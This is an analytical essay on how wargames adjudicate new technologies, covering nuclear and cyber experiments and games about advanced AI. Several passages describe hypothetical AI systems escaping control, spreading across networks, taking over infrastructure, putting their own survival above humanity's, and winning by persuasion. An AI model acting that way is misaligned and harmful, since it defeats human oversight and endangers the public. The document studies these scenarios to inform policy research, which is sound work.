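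Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, compared 209 games in which Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons with 216 in which they also had tailored ones. Orange had no nuclear weapons in any game. The 425 games had 1,275 places for players, and the same person could play more than once. Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people about similar choices. The percentages in this table are derived from the coefficients in the paper's statistical models.

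| Measure | High-yield weapons only | With tailored weapons | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with nuclear use | 73% | 73% | No |
| The same, leaving out the last round | 61% | 66% | No |
| Survey: recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% | Yes |
| Survey: recommended high-yield use | 33% | 20% | Yes |
| Survey: ranked nuclear use first | 9% | 15% | No |

In the games, tailored weapons raised the estimated odds of nuclear use by 2%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of more than half, so the results don't show that tailored weapons are harmless. Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, suggest that having any nuclear weapons may matter more than which kind, or that equal arsenals on both sides may have hidden an effect.

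The last round is a problem because players knew the game was ending and nobody could retaliate afterwards. Leaving it out increases the difference between the groups to about five points, though this could still be due to chance. Tantalus, the team's next game, ended after a random number of rounds.

The survey seems to show a much stronger effect, but some of it may come from how the researchers offered the choices. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had three nuclear options instead of one. That alone would probably have led more of them to pick at least one, even if the new weapons had not made nuclear war more attractive. When respondents had to rank their recommendations, few put a nuclear option first, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

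Players rarely used electromagnetic pulse weapons, which made up just under 4% of nuclear use, or cyber attacks. Letchford and colleagues think that players did not value temporary damage. This follows largely from the rules. A one-round power cut does little harm to a SIGNAL player, but a real one on the first night of a war might allow an air raid to succeed. The result is therefore a poor guide to whether governments would want such weapons.

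### Tantalus

A threat that works leaves little evidence, because a deterred attack looks the same as one that nobody planned. Tantalus, an online game from Sandia National Laboratories, makes the difference visible. According to Sandia's *Researchers develop a tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence*, each of the game's 12 to 18 rounds has four phases: planning, threats, revision and execution.

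Suppose Green secretly plans to attack Purple's factories. Purple, without knowing this, threatens to retaliate against any attack on the factories. Green can then change the plan or go ahead. If Green backs down, researchers can see both the planned attack and the threat that preceded the change.

Each of the three players leads a country and invests in its mining, infrastructure and manufacturing, or attacks the others by conventional, cyber or nuclear means. *Contextualizing and Characterizing Cyber Deterrence* (Kelvin, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) explains that these attacks differ in how much damage they do, how much the damage varies and how likely they are to harm the attacker too. Players may not learn who was behind some attacks until several rounds later. The rules build in the difficulty of identifying a hacker this way, so no umpire has to decide what each side knows. Players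 use up resources when they make a threat, but they gain an advantage in retaliating if the opponent attacks anyway.

The experiment varied which threats players could make, because threatening to use a cyber weapon can help the enemy to block or copy it. Letchford, Booth and colleagues (2021) presented the original plan to outside advisers in *Tracing House Advisory Committee Meeting*. The plan compared vague threats with specific ones, such as a ransomware attack on the economy, and cyber threats with conventional ones. It also removed the chat window so that players couldn't make threats that the software would miss. The finished game included nuclear weapons, which were not in the original plan.

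Sandia collected data from 394 games with 1,090 players. In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) report that threats of cyber attack were less effective than nuclear threats. Players planning a cyber attack were about as likely to back down when threatened as players planning a conventional one, but players made far fewer threats to prevent cyber attacks. Booth and Reddie conclude that governments may be neglecting threats as a useful way to prevent cyber attacks.

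The reported results don't include the size of the differences, so it is hard to judge how much a government should change its policy. The first two results may also depend on the rules. If a nuclear attack does more damage in the game, players have good reason to fear it more. The 2021 plan called for rough parity between cyber and conventional attacks, so it would be unsurprising that players gave up both equally readily. The shortage of threats against cyber attacks is more interesting, because players could choose when to make a threat. Making few of them might still be sensible if cyber attacks usually did less harm in the game, since players had to sacrifice something to make each threat.

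### Robotic vehicles at RAND

RAND used assumed effects on a much smaller scale to study armoured vehicles with AI. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop game about ground combat for *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Players fought an engagement between Russian forces and an American force about the size of a company, usually 100 to 200 soldiers.

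The researchers changed the game's rules and its engagement statistics, the figures used to determine combat results. The changes added remote-controlled and fully autonomous robotic combat vehicles, as well as vehicles whose AI gave them a better picture of their surroundings. They also made the new systems vulnerable to countermeasures such as jamming.

The participants played two games, one without the new systems and one with them. The remotely operated vehicles had clear weaknesses compared with the autonomous and crewed vehicles, and an enemy could easily exploit them. Players used the robots as armed scouts and often as bait. Red could stay where it was because the forces had relatively little reconnaissance and artillery to threaten it.

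The players' own decision to use robots as bait is the most useful of these results. It suggests that an army might want robots cheap enough to lose. The weakness of the remotely operated vehicles is closer to an assumption than a finding, because the researchers wrote the jamming rules.

Two games are far too few to show whether AI helps an army win. Even if the new systems made no difference, the side that had them would do better in the second game about half the time. The second game also introduced several systems at once, so comparing it with the first could not show which one mattered. Players kept changing how they used the vehicles as they discussed them with engineers, which would spoil a strict experiment but suited RAND's aim of helping soldiers and engineers work out what to require of a future vehicle. RAND called the exercise an experiment, but by the Marine Corps laboratory's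 categories it was closer to an exploratory game.

### When the assumed effect is wrong

When a wargame fixes a technology's effect in advance, the designer, rather than the umpire, has to guess what that effect would be. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer deliberately chose an extreme case. They acknowledge that such a powerful exploit is unlikely against a country with reasonable backup systems, but they reasoned that if it did not influence players, a weaker one would not either.

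That argument works only for results that showed no effect. Teams with an exploit became more aggressive, but a realistic exploit that might disable only a tenth of the enemy's missiles could have little or no such effect. Even the finding about vulnerability may not carry over to milder cases. Some players held back because they thought their own weapons would not launch. If they had expected to lose only part of their arsenal, they might have felt more pressure to use it early.

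The designers could build a sensitivity run into the experiment by giving teams no exploit or a weak, medium or strong one, each with or without a vulnerability. But that would make eight groups instead of four, with only about 14 of the 115 teams in each.

Even an experiment with only two groups needs many players when the outcome is rare. Suppose 9% of teams use nuclear weapons without a new technology and 18% use them with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, an experiment would need about 225 teams in each group. With five people per team, it would need about 2,250 players, nearly four times as many as the cyber-nuclear game had.

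Online games can reach such numbers only by simplifying the problem and recruiting widely. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a "trilemma" between a game's usefulness for analysis, its realism and its players' engagement. A game of SIGNAL took four hours on a board and one hour online, with some players recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Letchford and colleagues saw some players ignore the goals, provoke others for fun or fire nuclear weapons at random.

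Players in the cyber-nuclear game were more experienced, with 56% describing themselves as senior professionals, but only 16% claimed nuclear expertise. Such knowledge may affect how people play. In SIGNAL, players who said they knew about nuclear issues had about 26% lower odds of using nuclear weapons first, though the evidence fell short of the usual standard. But across whole games, Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences linked to education or experience.

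Nuclear weapons appeared in 73% of SIGNAL's high-yield games, but only 9% of teams used them in the worse of the two cyber-nuclear crises. The games' rules may explain this difference more than their players do. SIGNAL's designers deliberately left out any moral or political penalty for nuclear use because they wanted players to develop their own norms. Using a nuclear card therefore cost about as much as using other military cards, and it destroyed hexagons instead of cities. Cabinet members in the cyber-nuclear game had to persuade their colleagues, and one who pushed for a nuclear attack reported being "overruled and impeached".

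Neither percentage is a forecast of what a government would do. Comparing groups within one game is more reliable because they all share its artificial features, but those features can still change the effect of a new weapon. For example, if players already use nuclear weapons freely, introducing a smaller one can do little to weaken the taboo against using them.

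## Games about advanced AI, 2018–2026

The cyber-nuclear game's designers could describe the exploit in a few sentences, because players only had to know what it might do to Other State's missiles. Advanced AI is harder to describe because much of its value in a war or crisis might lie in plans that nobody in the room, including the designer, has thought of.

Military schools, universities and research groups have built games about advanced AI since the late 2010s. Many of the games are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. In some, players go on to build superintelligence, which would be far better than people at almost everything. The umpires have to rule on systems more capable than any that existed when the designers wrote the rules.

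### Imitating a smarter side

In 2019 the US Army War College brought together about two dozen officers and civilian experts to work out how a wargame could include a military AI that nobody had built. Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain* reports that the college's designers had ten months and no new money to turn the group's ideas into a tabletop exercise or a computer simulation. Designers can add an aircraft carrier to a game as a new piece with its own range and odds of hitting, and RAND's experiment with robotic vehicles treated AI in much the same way, but a machine that helps a commander think has no such numbers.

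Most of the group's ideas left the machine out and changed what the human players could do.

| What the AI would do | Side with AI | Side without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Think faster | More time for each turn | Less time for each turn |
| Consider more options | More players, or suggestions from hundreds of people online | A small team that can consult only itself |
| Process intelligence quickly | Sees where the pieces are now | Sees where they were one or two turns ago |
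| Automate staff work | Orders take effect at once | Orders take effect one or two turns later |
| Link distant headquarters | Everyone in one room | Separate rooms, with messages passing through the umpire |

These are effects-based rulings, and they need no new technology. They also reward speed, which a game with six-hour moves does not. Suppose each turn lasts an hour and a convoy travels at 30 kilometres an hour. The side without AI sees where the convoy was one turn ago, and its orders take another turn to arrive, so its missiles land 60 kilometres behind the target. With ten-minute turns, they would land only ten kilometres behind. By choosing the length of a turn, the designers therefore also set the size of the AI's advantage, possibly without noticing.

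Extra time and extra players will probably produce more plans, but a further limit is that these will all be plans officers can think of. The group's partial answer was to let existing AI programs play a simplified wargame and to replace them as better ones appeared. CIA's *Snow Globe* (2025) describes a later system in which language models help run and adjudicate open-ended games, so that people can test how well they work with AI. Players then have to cope with the faults of a real tool, as they did with the network in Global 2000, though the tool can be no smarter than today's models.

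Most of the substitutes also represent an AI that is always right. A side that always sees the true positions, for example, never has to decide whether to trust its AI. The group considered varying the accuracy of players' information, but only for a computer version of the game.

The Army War College event was a design workshop, so it produced a list of techniques and no results from play. Its purpose was partly to persuade senior officers to pay for a larger AI programme. "Once they see it, the money will follow," one participant said. If a game gives one side more time, better information and faster orders, that side will usually win. Such a game might help officers picture what AI could do for them, but it would be poor evidence that they should buy it.

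### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race between governments and companies to build advanced AI. Its designers asked a facilitator, who runs the game and acts as its umpire, to decide how AI affects the world, and did not try to make any player smarter. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried an early version in July 2017, developed the game from 2018, and played it with almost no fixed rules until mid-2019.

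In the free-form version, described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019), players chose roles such as a president or the head of a technology company and could attempt anything, including espionage and sabotage. Each turn covered one or two years. The facilitator decided the results, sometimes using random numbers, and shared them with either one team or everyone. Rulings depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", which the researchers tried to improve by keeping up with work on AI and AI strategy.

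In one of these games, three players led the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment was 17.1%, China was preparing to build a small city on Mars, and several sources said that somebody had developed AGI. The sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. The facilitator supplied the unemployment figure, although it looks like the output of an economic model. The safety estimate was a better ruling because players could see from it how little anyone knew about whether the AGI was safe.

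After each game, the facilitator revealed any hidden information and asked players to record the rulings they disagreed with. This produced part of the record Rubel wanted umpires to keep. But by then the players had already acted on the disputed rulings, and their guesses about AI in 2035 might have been no better than the facilitator's.

In late summer 2019 the designers held a five-day workshop that produced a version with firmer rules. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies. When a team developed an AI product, it received a card listing the technology the product needed and the product's effect on the game's scores. The scores came to include each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. Another score, "world chaos", measured global instability, some of it caused by AI.

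The scores let a facilitator compare two teams without knowing how anyone's AI works. If a card adds two points to a team's cyber power, the team is more likely to win a contest that depends on it. But a tool that finds software flaws could help a team repair its own computers, break into a rival's, or both. A single score covers both abilities, so a team that has worked for years on defence may be equally good at attack in the game.

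Each team could also take two open-ended "policy actions" a turn, so with four teams the facilitator had at most eight to rule on, a tiny fraction of the orders in the Naval War College's Global 14B. This limit probably did as much as the cards to make rulings manageable. The cards also had a drawback, since Avin and colleagues found that players could be overwhelmed as the number of available AI capabilities grew.

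*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that the team ran between 2020 and 2024. Facilitators ruled privately on secret moves, required extra checks before a government could nationalise a company, and rolled dice at the end to decide whether the most advanced AI was safe. Even with these firmer rules, they had to judge many other actions on the spot.

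TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a typical case. An hour into one session, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. No product card could have settled that question, because it concerned how Chinese leaders would respond rather than what AI could do. A different moderator might have decided that the ban made China more cautious, and the players would have spent the next hour on a different crisis.

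Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Their evidence comes from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. Interviewing them is close to what Downes-Martin wanted, because it treats the umpires' beliefs as something to study. But the facilitators had also helped design the game and had ruled on the players' actions. If they already expected races to be dangerous, their rulings could have produced the pattern they later reported, and 43 games under similar rules would not reveal the bias.

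### RAND's attack without a ruling

RAND's Day After AGI exercises leave very little for an umpire to decide. Each exercise has two turns, which RAND has written in advance. Participants play the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator acting as the national security adviser leads their discussion. An exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation.

According to Girven, whose team runs the series, RAND had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That averages about 27 player hours a run, equivalent to 13 or 14 people playing for two hours each.

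*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyber attack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have started to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

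The attack is an inject, so no umpire had to decide whether AI agents could do all this. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how people might lose control of an AI, but they considered the possible harm large enough to justify studying the response. The 2017 infrastructure game used injects the same way, but its designers adjusted later attacks to fit what players had done. In Robot Insurgency, the officials' recommendations in the first turn don't change the second. A group that advises shutting down networks immediately will still learn a week later that the agents have spread.

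The most useful finding was that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on who had launched the attack. They wanted to prepare for a conflict near Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was AI agents. They also looked for steps that made sense either way, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. A ruling on the AI's technical skill would not have changed these choices, because they depended on what participants believed about the attacker.

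Participants also asked which machines the government could switch off and whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. In an ordinary wargame, an umpire would have had to invent an answer so that play could continue. RAND recorded these as questions the government should answer before a crisis.

Many participants thought an effective response to the AI agents might be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues attribute this to how far the agents had already spread in the scenario. If the designers had confined the agents to a few data centres, the same officials might have been much more hopeful, so their pessimism is weak evidence that the United States could not contain a real outbreak.

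The four groups also had very different mixes of players. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had 11 analysts and one current or former official, while the fourth had 11 officials and no analysts. All four groups worried about who was behind the attack, but this is only weak evidence that the concern did not depend on the players' profession, because the designers had hidden the attacker's identity and almost any group would have asked about it.

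### A person playing the AI

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, runs a tabletop exercise in which someone plays the AI, unlike in Robot Insurgency. The exercise is based on the group's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. On its *About Us* page, the group reports more than 30 runs, with players who have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

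The exercise takes about four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It starts in April 2027 in the scenario, when an American company has an AI that outperforms any human programmer and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose this moment because they considered it the last point when their forecast was anywhere close to robust. A version in Montréal starts in January 2028.

According to its event page, the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* hosted by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance has turns of about 30 minutes, each covering one to three months. The exercise mostly uses free adjudication. A facilitator known as "Reality" plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain.

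Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes playing the AI. Three different methods determined what the character was like:

| Feature of the AI | What determined it |
|---|---|
| Its values | A dice roll at the start |
| Its abilities | The *AI 2027* forecast, which made it more capable each round |
| Its plans | Adler |

A dice roll gave Adler's AI values that put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests but were not evil. Rolling for values is sensible because researchers disagree about what an advanced AI would want, and the roll stops the facilitator from choosing whichever answer makes the best story. It also lets the AI player know the AI's values while the other players have to find them out.

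The AI's plans are the weakest part. Adler points out that a superintelligence would soon have better ideas than its human player. The AI may lose because the player missed a winning move, or win because the facilitator approved a plan that would fail in reality. The Army War College's group had suggested using more players, and *The Treacherous Turn*, a 2023 role-playing game, does something similar by having several people play one AGI together. They may plan better than Adler could alone, but they are still limited to plans that people can devise.

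Persuasion is especially hard to rule on. The person playing the AI can try to convince the person playing the president, but this only tests how well one human can persuade another. The facilitator could rule instead that the AI's persuasion always works, but then the president's player would lose control of the decisions the exercise is supposed to study. A participant in a later run concluded that AIs could take over by persuasion early in the game, but wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive.

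The AI Futures Project says that most runs end with superintelligence, all include cyber attacks, and a few end in a world war. Superintelligence is common mostly because of the starting position and the forecast, since the AI's abilities grow every round unless somebody stops them. The wars are more interesting because players had to choose the steps that led to them, although the facilitator decided how each side's moves turned out.

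Facilitators also have little time for each ruling. If ten players each attempt two contested actions in a turn and the facilitator spends ten minutes on rulings, each action gets 30 seconds. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* had played in both an AI Futures exercise and The Endgame, a game for about 40 people, and wished that both could respond accurately to creative strategies instead of relying on quick decisions by the person in charge.

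The Endgame had even fewer rules. Players had no budgets or other resources, so a company could announce a new model and China could announce a cyber attack, subject only to the game master's approval. The team playing the public tried to overthrow the US government, and the game ended without a ruling on whether it had succeeded. Players also disagreed about whether the team called "The AI" represented an independent superintelligence or criminals misusing ordinary models. An umpire can't judge what the AI can do until the players and designers agree on what it represents.

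### Older methods in AI games

Designers of AI games have borrowed some military methods and left others largely unused.

| Method | AI game that uses it | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Injects | Robot Insurgency | Well for studying responses; they give no evidence that the event could happen |
| Effects-based rulings | Intelligence Rising | Fairly well, if someone can name the effect |
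| Staged adjudication | None found for the use of AI | Partly, because one AI's skill affects every step |
| Capability cards | Intelligence Rising, from 2019 | Well for a specific product, poorly for a general-purpose AI |
| Open debate about the odds | None found | Better for political reactions than for technical feats |
| Cleared cells | None found | In principle, but rival companies would have to trust the umpire |
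| Experimental variation | RAND's robotic vehicle games, with only two runs | Well for testing how people react to a stated capability |

#### Injects and cards

An inject can be less definite than the one in Robot Insurgency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an April 2025 exercise in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. They had to decide how much to do before they knew whether anything had happened. Ambiguous intelligence is more realistic than an announcement that AI agents are responsible, and the umpire still doesn't have to rule on how an AI might escape.

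Cards are more restrictive. An AI that translates intercepted messages has a fairly clear use, so a designer can estimate how much faster a headquarters would work with it. A card for AGI would have to cover everything from designing weapons to writing speeches. Intelligence Rising partly avoided this problem by using separate cards for products and leaving policy actions open, but the facilitator then had to adjudicate the most unusual uses of AI.

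#### Stages

To rule on whether the attack in Robot Insurgency succeeds, instead of announcing it, an umpire would have to judge four steps. The AI agents would have to escape from a company's computers, find other machines to run on, avoid detection, and take control of vehicles and power systems. If each step has a 60% chance of success, the attack has about a 13% chance (0.6^4).

But all four steps depend on how capable the AI is. Suppose it is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 30% chance. The average for each step is still 60%. A strong AI completes all four steps 66% of the time and a weak one about 1% of the time, so the overall chance is 33%. Multiplying the four averages would give 13%, less than half of that.

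The umpire can correct this by rolling once for the AI's ability, keeping the result secret, and using the matching odds at every step, though the 90% and 30% would still be guesses. The AI Futures exercise already uses much the same method for the AI's values.

#### Open debate

Participants in RAND's exercises debate what the president should do, but not how likely an action is to work. Players in Intelligence Rising can object to a ruling after it is made. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss matrix games as a common way to structure rulings in complicated exercises, but leave the rulings in their own game to the facilitator.

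Debate would suit some of the hardest rulings in these games, such as whether a president would nationalise a company or how China might respond to a chip ban. Former officials know a lot about these questions, and they could have challenged the moderator's ruling on Taiwan. They know much less about what a superintelligence could do to a power grid. AI researchers may know more, but the Montréal event recommends *AI 2027* as background reading, so a panel of players from that event might agree on the odds mainly because they had read the same forecast.

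#### Company secrets and cleared cells

The most capable AI may be a model that a company has not released, a possibility central to RAND's Two Moonshots scenario. In it, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company says it already has AGI and wants government support. Girven reports that the need for credible technical verification was a recurring theme across six runs. The officials in the scenario couldn't check the company's claim, and the players had only the briefing to judge it by.

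An AI game could handle real company secrets much as the military handles a secret jammer. Suppose a researcher who is playing knows that an unreleased model can find a certain kind of software flaw in a day, but the facilitator rules that it takes a month. The researcher must either reveal the secret or let the mistake stand, unless the game has a cleared cell. There, the researcher could tell one umpire, who would announce only that the flaw had been found after a day.

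A government can clear people for its own secrets, but no single authority controls the secrets of several competing companies. In a cell with staff from three companies, each company would learn what its rivals had built. Giving each company its own umpire, or having one outsider sign confidentiality agreements with all three, would avoid this but have the same drawbacks as dividing military umpires by clearance. As with the jammer, the announced result could also reveal that the model exists.

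#### Experimental variation

Keeping an AI's abilities the same and changing one thing between groups would avoid most of these difficulties. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, but to improve the discussion, not to compare groups. In one variant of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the American government pushed for a long pause in AI development and the humans won easily. In another, China took the lead on safety and the AIs won easily. One run of each can't show that the difference came from which government wanted the pause, because the players and the dice rolls could also explain it.

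The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, is well placed to do better because Jacquelyn Schneider, who helped design the cyber-nuclear experiment, leads its wargaming programme. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas) records a crisis game that ran from August 2023 to November 2024. Participants from government, the military, industry and universities had to decide how to use a new AI tool as tension grew between the United States and China over Taiwan. The catalogue entry doesn't explain how the designers decided outcomes or whether every group received the same tool. But according to the *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative*, Hoover's open archive holds the materials and data from its games, so other researchers can repeat or change them.

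Such a game can be used to study how much players trust AI. A designer could tell half the groups that the tool is right 95% of the time and the other half 70%, then compare how many follow its advice to attack. The umpire would not need to know how the tool works. However, the results would apply only to a tool with those stated accuracy rates, and players might trust a number in a briefing more than a real machine that had just made a mistake.

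RAND's short format would also suit an experiment. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, players learn who carried out the attack and, at the same time, that it is getting worse. RAND could instead give every group the same damage, blaming China in half the runs and AI agents in the rest. If all 52 runs in the series had used this design, there would have been 26 groups for each version. That would be enough to reliably detect a large effect, such as 30% of groups choosing to cooperate with China in one version and 70% in the other, but not a difference of ten percentage points.

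In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project proposes an online game in which language models could play the other characters, with the goal of eventually reaching millions of players. Online play would make the game easier to repeat many times, as it did for SIGNAL. The designers would need to use the same language model throughout an experiment, since otherwise a difference between early and late players might come from a model update.

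## Where AI's generality and speed defeat these methods, 2025–2026

An umpire in an ordinary game has to decide what an AI can do, whereas an experimenter can hold its abilities fixed. Umpires have usually kept such judgments manageable by giving each weapon or action its own row in a table and assuming that the row stays roughly right until someone revises it. The interwar staff, for example, could change the value of a bomb without changing that of a torpedo. Advanced AI undermines both habits because one model can affect many kinds of action and the models improve within months.

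### One advance, many rows

Suppose Blue plans five actions in one move, all of which depend on the same AI model. Blue will use it to find a flaw in Red's air-defence software, decode intercepted messages, forge orders from a Red general, redesign a jammer and route supply ships around Red's submarines. A different specialist rules on each action and gives it a 30% chance of success.

If the outcomes are independent, all five actions succeed 0.24% of the time (0.3^5), or about once in 400 games. If success depends only on whether the model is good enough, the actions succeed or fail together, and the chance that all five succeed is 30%.

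| Actions that succeed | Five separate rolls | One roll for all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 70% |
| One or two | 67% | 0% |
| Three or four | 16% | 0% |
| All five | 0.24% | 30% |

Blue averages 1.5 successes either way, so an analyst who looked only at averages would miss the difference. Separate rolls usually give Blue a mixture of successes and failures, while a single roll gives it either nothing or everything. An umpire who rolls five times will almost never show the players what happens when Red's defences fail all at once, which may be what the sponsor most needs to see.

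Even a looser link makes a large difference. Say there is a 30% chance that the model is strong. A strong model succeeds at each action 80% of the time and a weak one about 9% of the time, so each action still has about a 30% chance. All five actions succeed in about 10% of games, about 40 times as often as with separate rolls.

The umpires should also adjust the odds of later actions after seeing early results. If Blue's first action succeeds, the model is probably strong, and the second action's chance of success rises from 30% to 66%. If the first action fails, that chance falls to 15%. Specialists who rule on their own actions without conferring will miss this. One secret roll for the model's strength would fix this, as it would for the stages of a single attack, but somebody still has to guess how closely the five actions are linked.

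Recent work on cryptography shows how much one advance might affect and how hard it is to tell whether it has. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are US standards for protecting encryption keys and digital signatures against future quantum computers. A wargame's adjudication table might have separate rows for reading the enemy's messages, forging orders and planting a false software update. If the systems involved all used these standards, a practical attack on module lattices, the mathematics the standards share, would change every row at once.

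In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some module-lattice problems. Unreleased Claude models found the attack, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). Anthropic had sent the results on 16 November to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts. The panel published its conclusions two weeks later in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026).

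The panel found that breaking the current standards this way would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The advance was theoretical. It showed that security would grow more slowly than expected if engineers enlarged a part of the design that the current standards keep at a fixed size. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. But CIRG expected somebody to improve the attack soon and did not know whether the improvements would matter in practice.

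An umpire who heard on 16 November only that AI had found a new attack on module lattices might have wrongly let Red read all of Blue's messages. The umpire might instead have ignored the news, which would have been right only for the time being. Specialists needed up to two weeks to work this out, and used AI models to help estimate how much computing the attack would take, whereas Naval War College umpires may have two hours for a whole move.

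On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had discovered flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. These flaws have nothing to do with the lattice results, and they leave the newer standards untouched. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they moved up the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Because they are keeping their methods secret, a game designer that week would have known that several rows needed changing, but not by how much.

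However, the lattice results also show that a general capability does not succeed everywhere. Anthropic reported no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on a second family, unstructured lattices. Some of its results strengthened the case for that family. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found similar unevenness in political science, where the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published but mostly fail to pick better questions.

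A single roll for all five of Blue's actions would therefore exaggerate how closely their outcomes are linked. The true chance that all five succeed is between 0.24% and 30%, and an umpire has little evidence for choosing a point in that range.

### Values that expire

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently AI models choose experiments. On each of eight AI research tasks, the model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it on a single chip, and the model reads the results before proposing another. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the tasks, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task is the standard. If the best expert on a task needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient.

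Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months. A value that a designer fixed nine months before a game would be three doublings out of date, and so wrong by a factor of eight. The margin of error for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so the factor could be anywhere from 3.5 to 39.

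The models' final scores, ignoring how much computing they used, have improved far more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. This table applies both trends to delays common in wargaming.

| Delay | Length | Growth in efficiency | Growth in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A four-move game played by email | 4 months | 2.5 times | 1.2 times |
| A value fixed nine months before play | 9 months | 8 times | 1.5 times |
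| The time the Army War College's designers had to build an AI game | 10 months | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| A yearly revision of the rules | 12 months | 16 times | 1.8 times |

Efficiency is the better guide for a game about how soon a laboratory with limited chips will get a result, and the final score is better for a game about how good that result will be. Neither measures how likely a military action is to succeed. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers, and a war offers little of either. There is also evidence that choosing experiments well is not enough to automate research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Owen concludes from early evidence that it cannot yet do so.

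An umpire could adjust a 30% chance of success by assuming that a more efficient AI gets more attempts in the same time, since multiplying 30% by eight would give more than 100%. With eight independent attempts instead of one, the chance rises to 94% (1 − 0.7^8). With one and a half times as many attempts, which matches the growth in final scores, it rises to just over 40%. The old value is out of date in both cases, but using it would distort a game much less in the second.

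Designers' preparation time is the delay that matters, because no model improves much during a two-hour ruling. Yearly revisions to the rules were enough for aircraft between the world wars, but an AI's efficiency would grow sixteenfold in the year between editions.

Games set in the future have a worse problem. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would grow by a factor of 256 in two years, but the margin of error on the doubling time allows for any factor from 28 to about 18,000. The trend could also change again, as it did in December 2025, when the doubling time fell abruptly from 14 months to three.

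ARI's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), an advocacy article, argues that US defence wargaming cannot repeat and revise its games fast enough for AI. ARI wants Congress to fund a joint centre that would train wargamers, measure how well games work and organise their records. More frequent games would help keep the tables up to date, but they would not restore the interwar cycle on their own, because it also depended on trials with real ships.

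Designers could make some values last longer by recording the gap between the two sides instead of each side's ability. If efficiency doubles every three months, a side that is six months behind is a quarter as efficient, whatever the date. This works only while the gap stays the same, and the gap closes immediately if Red steals Blue's model.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Free adjudication and open debate don't need a table, but they rely on experts who know roughly what AI can do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

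| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
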